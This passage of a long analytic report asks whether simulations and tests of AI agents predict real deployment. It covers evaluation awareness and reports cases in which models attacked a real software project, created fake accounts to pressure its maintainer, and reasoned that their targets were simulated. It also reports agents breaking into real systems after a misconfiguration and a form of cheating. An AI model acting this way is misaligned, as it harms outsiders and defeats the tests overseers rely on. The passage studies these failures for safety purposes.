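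### Language models in place of buyers and merchants

Larger-scale tests replace people altogether, often with more language models. Blockchain records provide one way to check whether these substitutes trade like the real participants. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces*, Sashihara, Fujita and colleagues (2025) compared simulated trading with sales on Ocean Protocol, a blockchain-based marketplace for datasets. Each simulated buyer has a goal, such as predicting the results of basketball games, and can plan, search, buy, analyse, wait or leave. Sellers can change prices, update their data or offer something new.

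The researchers compared how often each dataset sold, how much each buyer bought and how often buyers returned for the same data. Simulations using language models came closer to the real patterns than traditional simulations with simple rules. This is encouraging, but the simulation's design partly explains why a few datasets sell far more than the rest, as they do in the real market. Every new simulated buyer has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a goal based on whatever is already selling best, and that rule alone pushes sales towards a few popular datasets. A simulated market can also have the right distribution of sales while individual buyers choose for quite different reasons than people do, which would matter as soon as a designer changed the rules.

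In *MAS4BE*, a conference paper released in advance, Wang, Zhao and Ma (2027) tested a simulator in the field. The simulator copies a business in which 30 sales representatives sell services such as advertising to about 20,000 merchants. It starts from the company's records of each merchant and each past contact. Every simulated day, some sales agents contact some merchant agents. A language model writes each merchant's response and proposes changes to the merchant's state, such as more trust or less interest. Ordinary code limits those changes and calculates the probability of a purchase.

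Wang and colleagues compared their simulator with reality in two ways, neither of which tests all of the simulator's intended uses. In the first, they compared the simulated merchants' average readiness to buy with the actual share of merchants who made a first purchase on each of 28 days. The correlation ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 across four products, with an average of 0.84. The researchers hadn't used two of those products to develop the system. A conventional statistical model with much of the same day-to-day information reached 0.59, and a version of the simulator with no language model reached 0.70.

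As with block arrival times, the correlation can be high even if the simulator predicts far too many purchases. The simulator also received new business data every day, so the result shows that it can follow events one day at a time, but not that it could forecast a whole month at the start.

Interaction between the merchants seems to have contributed little to the match. In a test of one product with a smaller language model, the researchers removed peer influence and the other population-wide effects, which made up most of the interaction, and the correlation fell only from 0.643 to 0.625. The good match therefore offers little reassurance to a developer who wants to study emergent behaviour.

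The second comparison was a randomised trial with 29,526 merchants. In one group, representatives received lists of merchants ranked by the company's existing score. In another, the lists were ranked by a new method that also used the simulator's output. A third group had the same method without that output.

| Ranking | Merchants who bought within 28 days |
|---|---|
| Existing score | 1.85% |
| New method without the simulator | 1.89% |
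| New method with the simulator | 2.43% |

Each group had 9,842 merchants, and adding the simulator produced roughly 53 more purchases than the new method alone. The third group makes this convincing because it rules out the possibility that any new list would have helped. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 1.01 percentage points.

The trial tests whether the simulator helps people decide whom to call, but it doesn't test the simulator's answers to the "what if" questions someone would ask before releasing an agent population. Wang and colleagues explored one such question by raising the limit on each representative's daily contacts in the simulation. Simulated purchases of one product rose from 35.4 to 40.6 a day when the limit went from 3 to 10, and raising it to 20 added nothing more. Real merchants were buying only about 24 a day,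 so the simulated level was clearly too high, and nobody tried the different limits on real merchants.

The researchers state that these figures are model outputs, not estimates of cause and effect. Lucas's objection also applies, because the records describe how merchants behaved under the old pattern of calls. A merchant who hears from the sales team twice as often may start to ignore it. The company could test this by giving a random half of the representatives a higher limit for a month and comparing the result with a prediction written down beforehand.

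### Backtests and trading with real money

Financial trading looks like the easiest place to compare simulation with real use, because every price is recorded. Traders have long backtested strategies by running them on past prices and adding up what each would have earned. A backtest is a simulation in which the trader's actions cannot affect the market.

That last assumption fails as soon as the trader places a real order. A large purchase pushes the price up, just as a liquidator's sale pushes it down. This effect is called price impact. A language model may also take many seconds to read the news and choose a trade, and the price can move before its order arrives. This delay hurts more often than it helps, because an agent usually buys when it has seen a reason for the price to rise, and faster traders who have seen the same reason buy first.

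Small costs add up quickly when an agent trades often. A strategy that gains 0.2 per cent per trade in a backtest would grow the account by 49 per cent over 200 trades. If market impact and delay each cost 0.05 per cent when buying and again when selling, and fees take another 0.05 per cent in all, the total cost is 0.25 per cent per trade. Each trade would then lose 0.05 per cent, and the account would shrink by almost 10 per cent over the same 200 trades.

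Backtests of language models have the additional weakness that they may measure recall of past events. A model trained in 2025, for example, may do well in a backtest over March 2020 because its training data include accounts of that month's crash. Testers can avoid this by using only prices from after the training data end, but that leaves a short period to test on.

Live contests avoid the problem because the outcomes can't be in the models' training data. In October 2025, the company Nof1 launched Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. When the first season ended in early November, two had made a profit and four had lost money. Each model had one account for less than three weeks, so the ranking reflects both skill and luck, as does the result of a single run of an artificial town. Comparing simulation with real use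 would also require running the same agents through a simulation of the same weeks, and published comparisons of that kind appear to be very scarce.

A developer can collect one fairly cheaply. The agent's log already shows the market price when it decided to trade, which is the price a simple backtest would have used. The cost that the backtest left out of each purchase is then

(price paid − price at decision) ÷ price at decision.

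If the agent decides to buy at $100.00 and pays $100.12, the backtest understated the purchase price by 0.12 per cent. A few hundred trades would give a reasonable average for the effect of delay on price.

A backtest or a contest between six small accounts would reveal little about price impact, because an order from a $10,000 account hardly moves a large market. Price impact becomes dangerous when many people use the same agent. If one agent's order raises the price by 0.001 per cent and impact grows in proportion to the amount traded, 10,000 copies placing the same order at once would raise it by about 10 per cent. Neither test would show this, so the developer would have to simulate a market in which the agents' own orders set the price.

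## Agents that recognise a test

A simulated market in which 10,000 trading agents move the price is useful only if the agents would trade the same way with real money. The fourth premise of the transfer argument is that agents do not act differently because they are in a test. Blockchain developers rarely have to worry about this, because ordinary software behaves differently in a test only if somebody writes code to make it do so, as Volkswagen's engineers did to pass emissions tests.

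A language model can recognise a test without anyone writing such code. It may infer that its surroundings are not real from an empty inbox, prices that are all round numbers, or a customer called John Test. Test recognition, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it says so.

An agent that recognises a test can distort the results in either direction. It may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks its surroundings are artificial and so nobody can get hurt, or better if it thinks somebody is judging its conduct.

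### Telling, saying and acting

An agent may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting differently. Only a change in its actions breaks the fourth premise, but that is harder to measure than whether the agent recognises or mentions the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions about where the record came from. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

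Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored their company's older ones. Several newer generations have come out since and probably do better still. Tests of agents may also be easier to spot than tests of chatbots. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Needham and others in which the best score was 0.83 across all records but 0.95 on agents' tasks.

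These scores depend partly on who wrote the real conversations. All the models rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike, and the writer's identity explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores. A researcher who takes real conversations from one company's model and tests from another's may partly be measuring whether models can tell the two writing styles apart.

Asking a model whether it is reading a test may plant the idea. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models as they read prompts from tests and from real use. The classifier distinguished the two kinds of prompt in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but they may never use it.

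To measure how often models say they are being tested, researchers search the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a grading scale that gives a hedged remark, such as "this might be a test", a lower score than a confident one. The rate of such remarks can change a great deal during training. Li and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that it rose from 20 to 80 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware, so counting remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise a test.

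To measure whether recognition affects behaviour, an experiment must change the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the task the same. One method is to find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies recognition and strengthen or suppress it. *EvalDetectBench* cites several studies in which this changed how safely models behaved, so recognition can cause good or bad conduct. Another method is to change the information the model receives, as British government researchers did after one of their tests went wrong.

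### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

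The worst case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day in October, counts nine bad runs among Mythos 5's 43, so the model accounted for nine of the ten bad runs.

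During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to test whether Mythos 5 attacked them because it thought they weren't real.

When a task becomes too long for a model to handle at once, the harness replaces the earlier steps with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on in an artificial environment or asked it what it thought of the attack.

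The added evidence changed Mythos 5's answers about its target but did not lower its rate of attack. With about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They compiled 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, and all 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year.

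Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question, because the mismatch was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The replays were also artificial, so a model might have doubted the added information without saying so. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often.

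A developer therefore can't learn why an agent did something just by asking it or reading its reasoning. If Mythos 5's remarks about simulated people had caused its attacks, clearer information would have prevented them.

### Two readings of the improvement

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 artificial security challenges and gave them to eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

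| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate rose from each OpenAI model to the next, but fell sharply in the Claude models released after Mythos 5. Those newer Claude models may be better behaved, or they may be as willing to attack as Mythos 5 was but better at noticing that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its conduct 45 per cent of the time. The newer Claude models did both much more often.

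Attacks would become rarer under either explanation, so the table can't show which is right. The models' stated reasons don't settle it either. The newer Claude models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or outside the task, as a well-behaved model would, but a model that believed an examiner was reading might write the same thing.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may partly explain why the newer models rarely attacked, while AISI can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be partly right. A useful next experiment would be to suppress the internal signs of recognition in the newer models and run the same 100 challenges again. If attacks stayed rare, better training would be the more likely explanation, unless the intervention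 had damaged the models in some other way.

GPT-5.5's clean record has a different weakness. Its stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier, whether or not it recognised the test.

### Why a clean result is weaker evidence than a failure

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new booking agent is risky, meaning that it would cheat customers in real use. A risky agent behaves well in 80 per cent of tests because it recognises them. A safe agent behaves well in 99 per cent and fails the rest by accident. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the agent is risky after one clean test:

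(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 17%.

After one failed test, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 83%.

The developer's opinion barely changed after the clean result but reversed after the failure. If risky agents couldn't recognise tests and behaved well in only 10 per cent of them, one clean result would have reduced the chance that the agents are risky to about 2.5 per cent.

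Repeating the test helps only if the agent might miss the clues next time. If a risky agent has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising each test, ten clean results reduce the chance that the agent is risky to about 3 per cent. But if all ten tests use the same implausible hotel names, an agent that notices them once will probably notice them every time, so ten clean results are little more informative than one.

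In April 2026, UK AISI reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. But it said it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

A failed test is strong evidence that an agent is risky only if safe agents rarely fail. Safe agents may fail more often if they misbehave because they think nothing is real, as people do in games. Suppose this leads agents that would be safe in real use to misbehave in 15 per cent of tests. A failure then raises the chance that an agent is risky from the developer's initial estimate of 20 per cent to only 25 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret because, in 89 per cent of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

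Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such failures as important evidence, because models also mistake real situations for simulations. They cite an OpenAI figure that agents showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal use. At that rate, agents would show such signs in about 7,600 of every million real tasks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models could easily have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. If an agent avoids causing harm only when it knows its actions are real, it is dangerous whenever somebody misinforms it.

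### More realistic tests and replays

The most direct remedy is to remove the clues. A developer can fill the inbox with old messages, give the hotels ordinary names and prices, and make the websites occasionally fail. But finding every clue is hard. UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and took steps to hide who was running it. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

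Realism can also endanger outsiders. Access to the real internet made AISI's July test more realistic, but it let Mythos 5 reach a real maintainer. AISI no longer gives agents that access by default in its cyber tests.

Another remedy is to replay recorded interactions with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading program then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same program on live conversations to check how well the earlier counts had predicted the model's behaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

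The models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the replays as in live use, and far less often than in conventional tests. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replays had predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. They were less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall.

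The largest error was in predicting a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one, such as tools that didn't respond realistically. Similar levels of test recognition therefore don't guarantee an accurate forecast.

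The method suits conversations better than negotiations. Each replay covers only one reply, because the user's next message was an answer to the old model. If a recorded booking agent offered a hotel $100 and the new one offers $90, the recording doesn't contain the hotel's answer to $90. Testers have to simulate that answer, which brings back the problems of artificial counterparties. Recordings also can't include kinds of customers or fraud that haven't appeared yet.

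Comparing test results with live behaviour, as OpenAI did, can reveal a difference that nobody predicted. It can't prevent the first harm, because the agent must already be in use, and it needs live monitoring that can detect the misbehaviour. It also won't identify the cause unless the developer can rule out differences in tools and users. The digital bank Nubank takes these limits into account when it uses simulation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank's developers run 100 simulated customer-service conversations in under ten minutes to catch faults, such as failed tool calls, but base the decision to deploy an agent on results with real customers.

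### Recognition in groups of agents

The measurements above all concern one agent at a time, so they don't show whether being in a group makes an agent more or less likely to recognise a test. There are reasons to expect either.

A group has more chances to notice a clue. If each agent has a probability p of raising the possibility of a test, and n agents do so independently, the chance that at least one does is

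1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With Mythos 5's rate of 2 per cent, the chance that at least one agent in a group of 100 recognises the test is 87 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because agents built on the same model tend to notice or miss the same things. But if one agent recognises the test and can send messages, it can tell the others. Even agents that never hear about the test may behave differently, because they are dealing with counterparties that are behaving better than usual. A market could therefore look honest because a few influential agents had recognised the test.

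On the other hand, other agents can make a test harder to recognise because their behaviour isn't scripted. A hotel run by an agent haggles, changes its mind and makes mistakes, whereas a scripted hotel that always replies with the same polite sentence is an obvious sign of a test. The choice of model for the other agents could matter too, since *EvalDetectBench* found that models judged some models' conversations to be much more lifelike than others.

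A developer could measure the effect with existing tools. It could run the same booking assistant against scripted hotels and then in a market full of other agents, and search the messages and reasoning from both runs for signs of suspicion. After each run, it could ask a separate copy of every assistant what it thought the exercise was for, so that the question didn't alert the others. It could also check the log to see when an agent first mentioned a test and whether prices or complaints changed afterwards.

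## How much a clean simulation shows, and how to stage a release

Agents that never suspect a test can still pass it by luck, or because nothing difficult happened in it. The fifth premise of the transfer argument is that the runs cover the failures that matter. Developers can't establish this for rare failures by repeating ordinary runs, because they would need far too many. They can find more failures by searching for them deliberately, and limit the damage from those they miss by releasing agents in steps.

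### What 300 clean runs rule out

Suppose a developer runs an artificial hotel market 300 times without a serious failure. If the true chance of failure in each run is p, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about

3 ÷ n.

After 300 clean runs, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower. But if 1,000 of these markets run every day after release, a 1 per cent rate would mean ten failures a day, which the test barely rules out. To rule out more than one failure a year with the same confidence, the developer would need about 1.1 million clean runs. At $700 for a run with five hundred assistants, that would cost about $770 million.

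*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to the hotel market. If the program that checks the runs misses half of all failures, the upper limit doubles to 2 per cent. If all 300 runs imitate a calm week in August, the limit applies only to such weeks.

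Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that "zero is not a rate". They trained a small model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 attempts, the model typically made no mistakes before or after the training, so a test of that size couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

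### Searching for failures

A developer can find rare failures faster by choosing the conditions most likely to cause them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) with a simulated robot that had learned to stand. With random starting positions, they needed about 110,000 attempts to see it fall. They then trained a second program on records of earlier versions of the robot that fell more often, to predict which positions were likely to make it fall. Using those predictions to choose starting positions, they needed about 33 attempts.

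The method works only if older versions fail in similar ways to the new one. That is doubtful for language models, since successive generations of Claude coordinated very differently in Anthropic's experiments. But developers can search for failures without old records. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes simulated customers that try to make an agent fail while keeping the same goal and giving the agent all the information it needs. One effective tactic was holding back a detail until late in the conversation, as real customers often do. The study suggests that ordinary simulated customers can make agents look more reliable than they are.

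Attackers run by language models can also invent tactics that no programmer listed. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) reports that such attackers found ways to exploit the timing of a simulated currency's operations. But they were slow and expensive, so the large experiments used simple imitations that cost a thousandth as much. The runs repeated most often were therefore the least likely to produce a new attack.

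A search doesn't give a failure rate, because it changes how often each condition occurs. Suppose a search makes an airline collapse in 100 of 200 runs, and the booking assistants fail in 40 of those 100 and in none of the others. The failure rate in the search is 20 per cent. To estimate the real rate, the developer has to weight each failure by

how often the condition occurs in reality ÷ how often it occurs in the search.

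If an airline really collapses on one day in 1,000, the weight is 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002, and the estimated failure rate is 0.04 per cent. If it collapses on one day in 100, the estimate is 0.4 per cent. The search provides no information about which frequency is right. Fraud may have no fixed frequency, because criminals will repeat whatever works.

Researchers have made more progress on failures that come from a model's own random choices. Reichherzer and his co-authors compare a model before and after safety training, reverse the change, and exaggerate the reversal until the failure becomes common. They then count the failures and use the count to estimate the original rate. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. A developer can do this with its own models but not with a stranger's agent, because the method needs the probability of every possible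 next word from both versions of the model.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by altering a model to produce the event more often, then correcting for the alteration. Both studies used small models and fixed prompts, so neither shows that the methods would work in a market, where each agent's prompt depends on what the others have just done. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that such methods cause many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. The tests should therefore run in an environment with no connection to real systems.

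### Ten thousand agents that act like three

As in the example of the portfolio managers, extra agents add little information to a run if they tend to make the same choices. For N agents whose actions have an average correlation of r between any two, the effective number of independent agents is

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r].

With 10,000 agents and a correlation r of 0.3, the effective number of agents is about 3.3, so their average action varies about as much as the average of three or four independent agents would. Adding more agents hardly reduces this variation, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r. The formula applies only to averages, so a booking site would still receive requests from all 10,000 agents.

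The correlation can also rise in a crisis. From 1990 to 2022, the share prices of 20 large American companies had an average correlation of 0.18 in calm markets and 0.48 in turbulent ones. By the formula, the 20 shares counted as 4.5 independent ones in calm markets and only 2 in turbulent ones. A developer who measures the correlation between agents only in ordinary runs may underestimate how high it would be in a crisis.

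Better models may make this worse. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated markets with language-model traders and found that more capable models acted more alike. So a model can do better in every individual test and still add to the risk of the whole market. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, argue mathematically that a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once, so adding agents doesn't spread the risk. They chose their numbers to illustrate the argument rather than to describe a real market.

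### A model of AI-managed savings

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) used a simulation to try to put realistic numbers on this danger. Each client has an agent that forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the risk every day and trades. The agents' trades move prices, which can trigger further trades.

Kohli took daily share returns from the same 20 companies and used chatbot market shares from September 2026, when the largest provider had 80.5 per cent. The correlation between different providers' models, 0.48, comes from Ross and colleagues. The average correlation between two clients' agents is then

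r = (1 − h) × [0.48 + 0.52H],

where H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider, and h is the part of an agent's view that depends on its own client. With H at 0.66 and h at 0.4, r is 0.49, and the effective number of independent agents is about 2, however many clients there are. With a huge number of equally popular providers, H would fall to almost zero, but the effective number would rise only to 3.5.

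Kohli cites no measurement of h, and the result depends heavily on it. If h were 0.9, the highest value tried elsewhere in the study, the effective number would be about 12. The safer conclusion is that shared models impose some limit, not necessarily two.

More surprisingly, this limit had little to do with market-wide selling. Kohli measured how far the agents pushed the market down in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, and found that replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones made no detectable difference. Agents with similar opinions mostly sold one company's shares to buy another's, so the market as a whole hardly moved. The large falls came from automatic safety rules that required many agents to reduce their holdings at the same time. Together, varying those rules between clients, spreading sales over five days and limiting total sales reduced the worst falls by 63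 per cent.

A developer should therefore measure how correlated the agents' potentially harmful actions are, and how large those actions are. Agents can agree about which hotels are good without causing trouble, but if they all follow the same rule to cancel and rebook after a price change, they could empty a hotel overnight. Variety among models still helps when a single model goes wrong. In Kohli's simulation, false information caused a fall more than five times as large when it reached only the dominant provider's agents as when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers.

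Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. In 2020, the 20 shares fell by an average of 39.7 per cent from peak to trough, and the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, they made the fall 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and bought back before the lowest point. These replays show which kinds of crisis the rules would make worse, but they don't validate the model, since no such agents were trading at the time. Also, the real 2020 prices already reflected selling by older automated strategies.

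The simulated agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models, so they can't invent new ways to fail. Even for the failures the simulation includes, the estimates are imprecise. Two batches of runs had agents managing 5 per cent of the market and apparently used the same settings, but the worst five-day falls were 1.4 per cent in one batch and nearly 2 per cent in the other.

### What a test with few agents can miss

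Some failures appear only once a group is large enough. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents repeatedly choose between two words and rewarded them for choosing the same one. Over time, most groups settled on a single word. For one pair of words, the preference of single Llama agents reversed only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

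Outcomes in small groups also depend more on chance. In one case with a Qwen model, different runs settled on different words in smaller groups, but every run settled on the same word once the group had about 10,000 agents. If that word had stood for a harmful convention, agents in a small test might have avoided it by luck, while those in a full release would have adopted it every time. Running so many language models was impractical, so the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each possible history and simulated the large groups from those records. This works for a game with two words, but a hotel negotiation has far too many possible histories to record.

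The number of agents doesn't always matter this much. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found similar behaviour in groups of 20 to 500 agents, although larger groups were slightly more likely to adopt a bad consensus. Kohli got nearly the same results with 1,500 agents as with 6,000, because the share of the market they managed stayed the same. When that share rose from 1 to 15 per cent, the worst falls more than tripled. A developer who can't test thousands of assistants could therefore keep the proportions realistic, with fifty assistants competing for fifty rooms instead of five hundred. That would reproduce the competition for rooms, but it might miss a convention that forms only in a large group.

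### Five kinds of validity and a safety factor

In July 2025, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published guidance by Reid and colleagues on testing groups of agents that one organisation controls. They distinguish five kinds of validity, which the hotel market can illustrate:

| Kind of validity | Question for the developer |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the runs include every situation that matters, such as an airline collapse? |
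| Criterion | Do the test scores predict results that somebody has measured in real use? |
| Construct | Does the number of complaints really measure whether customers got a bad deal? |
| External | Would the assistants behave the same way with real hotels? |
| Consequential | Who gets hurt if the developer relies on the test and it is wrong? |

Content validity is close to the fifth premise, and external validity covers much of the other four. The guidance recommends four stages: simple simulations, realistic tests in a sealed environment, a pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. If one stage's results contradict an earlier stage's, the developer should find out why before going further. A pilot can mislead, because the extra supervisors may quietly fix problems that would otherwise persist.

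Reid and his co-authors also propose a safety factor. If a fraction p of simulated runs fail, the developer multiplies p by a number n to estimate the failure rate in real use, and chooses a larger n for a less trustworthy simulator. With a factor of 5, a simulated rate of 0.2 per cent gives an estimate of 1 per cent. This is better than treating the simulated rate as exact, but it doesn't help when no runs fail, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero.

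The developer could multiply the upper limit instead. After 300 clean runs, a factor of 5 would raise it from 1 to 5 per cent. This doesn't help if the simulator can't produce the failure at all. For example, no factor applied to SimBlock's results would have predicted the failure on Holesky.

The factor is also hard to defend without data from real use. OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations underestimated one kind of cheating by a factor of 21, and nobody could have calculated that error before release. A developer that has compared tests with real use over several releases could use its own record to set a separate factor for each kind of failure, but a developer releasing its first agents would have to guess.

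### How Ethereum stages an upgrade

Blockchain developers run a series of tests, each closer to real use, because they don't expect any single one to be enough. After simulations, they run the real software on small networks of their own, then on public testnets. They may also use a shadow fork, which means copying a live chain, applying the upgrade to the copy, and replaying real transactions on it.

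Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade shows how long a staged release can take. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Sets Sights on Glamsterdam Post-Fusaka Rollout* described a plan to launch in the first half of 2026, with 30 days for security audits and public bug hunts before and after each testnet trial. In April, *Glamsterdam Slips* (2026), from BlockEden, a company that sells blockchain services, argued that setting a credible launch date would require at least six to eight weeks of shadow-fork activity. By September, the developers had reached the specification for their eleventh test network.

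In August, the Ethereum Foundation (2026), which supports Ethereum's development, invited operators to try the Glamsterdam upgrade on an early public testnet called Platåberget. The upgrade changes the price of computation, which affects every wallet, and the foundation wanted people to find out what would break. On 22 October, the foundation postponed the trial on the Hoodi testnet, which was due four days later, and did not set a new date. The Defiant reports that past upgrades spent two to four months on public testnets.

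The live launch can have stages too. The Fusaka upgrade, which took effect on 3 December 2025, enabled Ethereum to carry more data for other networks, but the limit initially stayed at 9 packets per block. It was to rise to 15 on 9 December and 21 on 7 January 2026 (Ethereum Foundation, 2025). These stages limited the load on the network but not the money at risk. Lending protocols can limit that directly, as later versions of Aave do by capping how much of each token people can borrow.

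Caps also make rewards for reporting flaws more effective. Few projects can offer a reward that competes with a $50 million theft, but if a cap limits the theft to $200,000, a legal reward of $100,000 may be more attractive.

A developer of booking assistants could follow a similar sequence:

| Blockchain stage | Version for booking assistants | What it adds | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
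| Simulator | Simple programs in an artificial market | Many cheap runs and extreme conditions | Nothing |
| Private network | Real assistants in a sealed market | Faults in the real models and tools | Nothing, if the seal holds |
| Public testnet | A market open to other developers' agents | Strangers' software and tactics | Secrets the assistants reveal |
| Copy of the live chain | Copies of real hotel records | Realistic data and demand | Leaks of customers' data |
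| Launch with caps | A few real bookings with a spending limit | Real customers, money and fraud | Ruined trips, messages already sent |

The copied records are less useful for testing agents than for testing node software because, like OpenAI's replays, they don't show how anyone would respond to a new offer.

Caps also let a developer expose more value as evidence accumulates. Suppose the developer starts with 10 live markets a day, caps the loss in each at $1,000 and assumes a failure rate of 1 per cent. The expected loss is $100 a day. After 3,000 live markets without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 0.1 per cent, so the developer can run 100 markets a day with the same expected loss. But 3,000 markets at 10 a day take 300 days, and the next tenfold increase takes another 300.

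Few AI developers would keep the same model for that long. Reid et al. warn that even new wording in an agent's instructions can in effect make it a different agent, so the count should start again after each change. Lowering the cap saves more time than further testing. With a cap of $100 per market, the developer could run 100 markets on the first day for the same expected loss. The developer would also need a cap on the total across all markets, since assistants that share a model could fail in every market at once.

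The developer must also choose the right measure to monitor as the number of agents grows. In Kohli's simulation, the market's ordinary ups and downs barely changed even when agents managed 15 per cent of the market, so a developer watching only average daily price changes would have seen no reason to stop adding agents.

### How far a market can be sealed off

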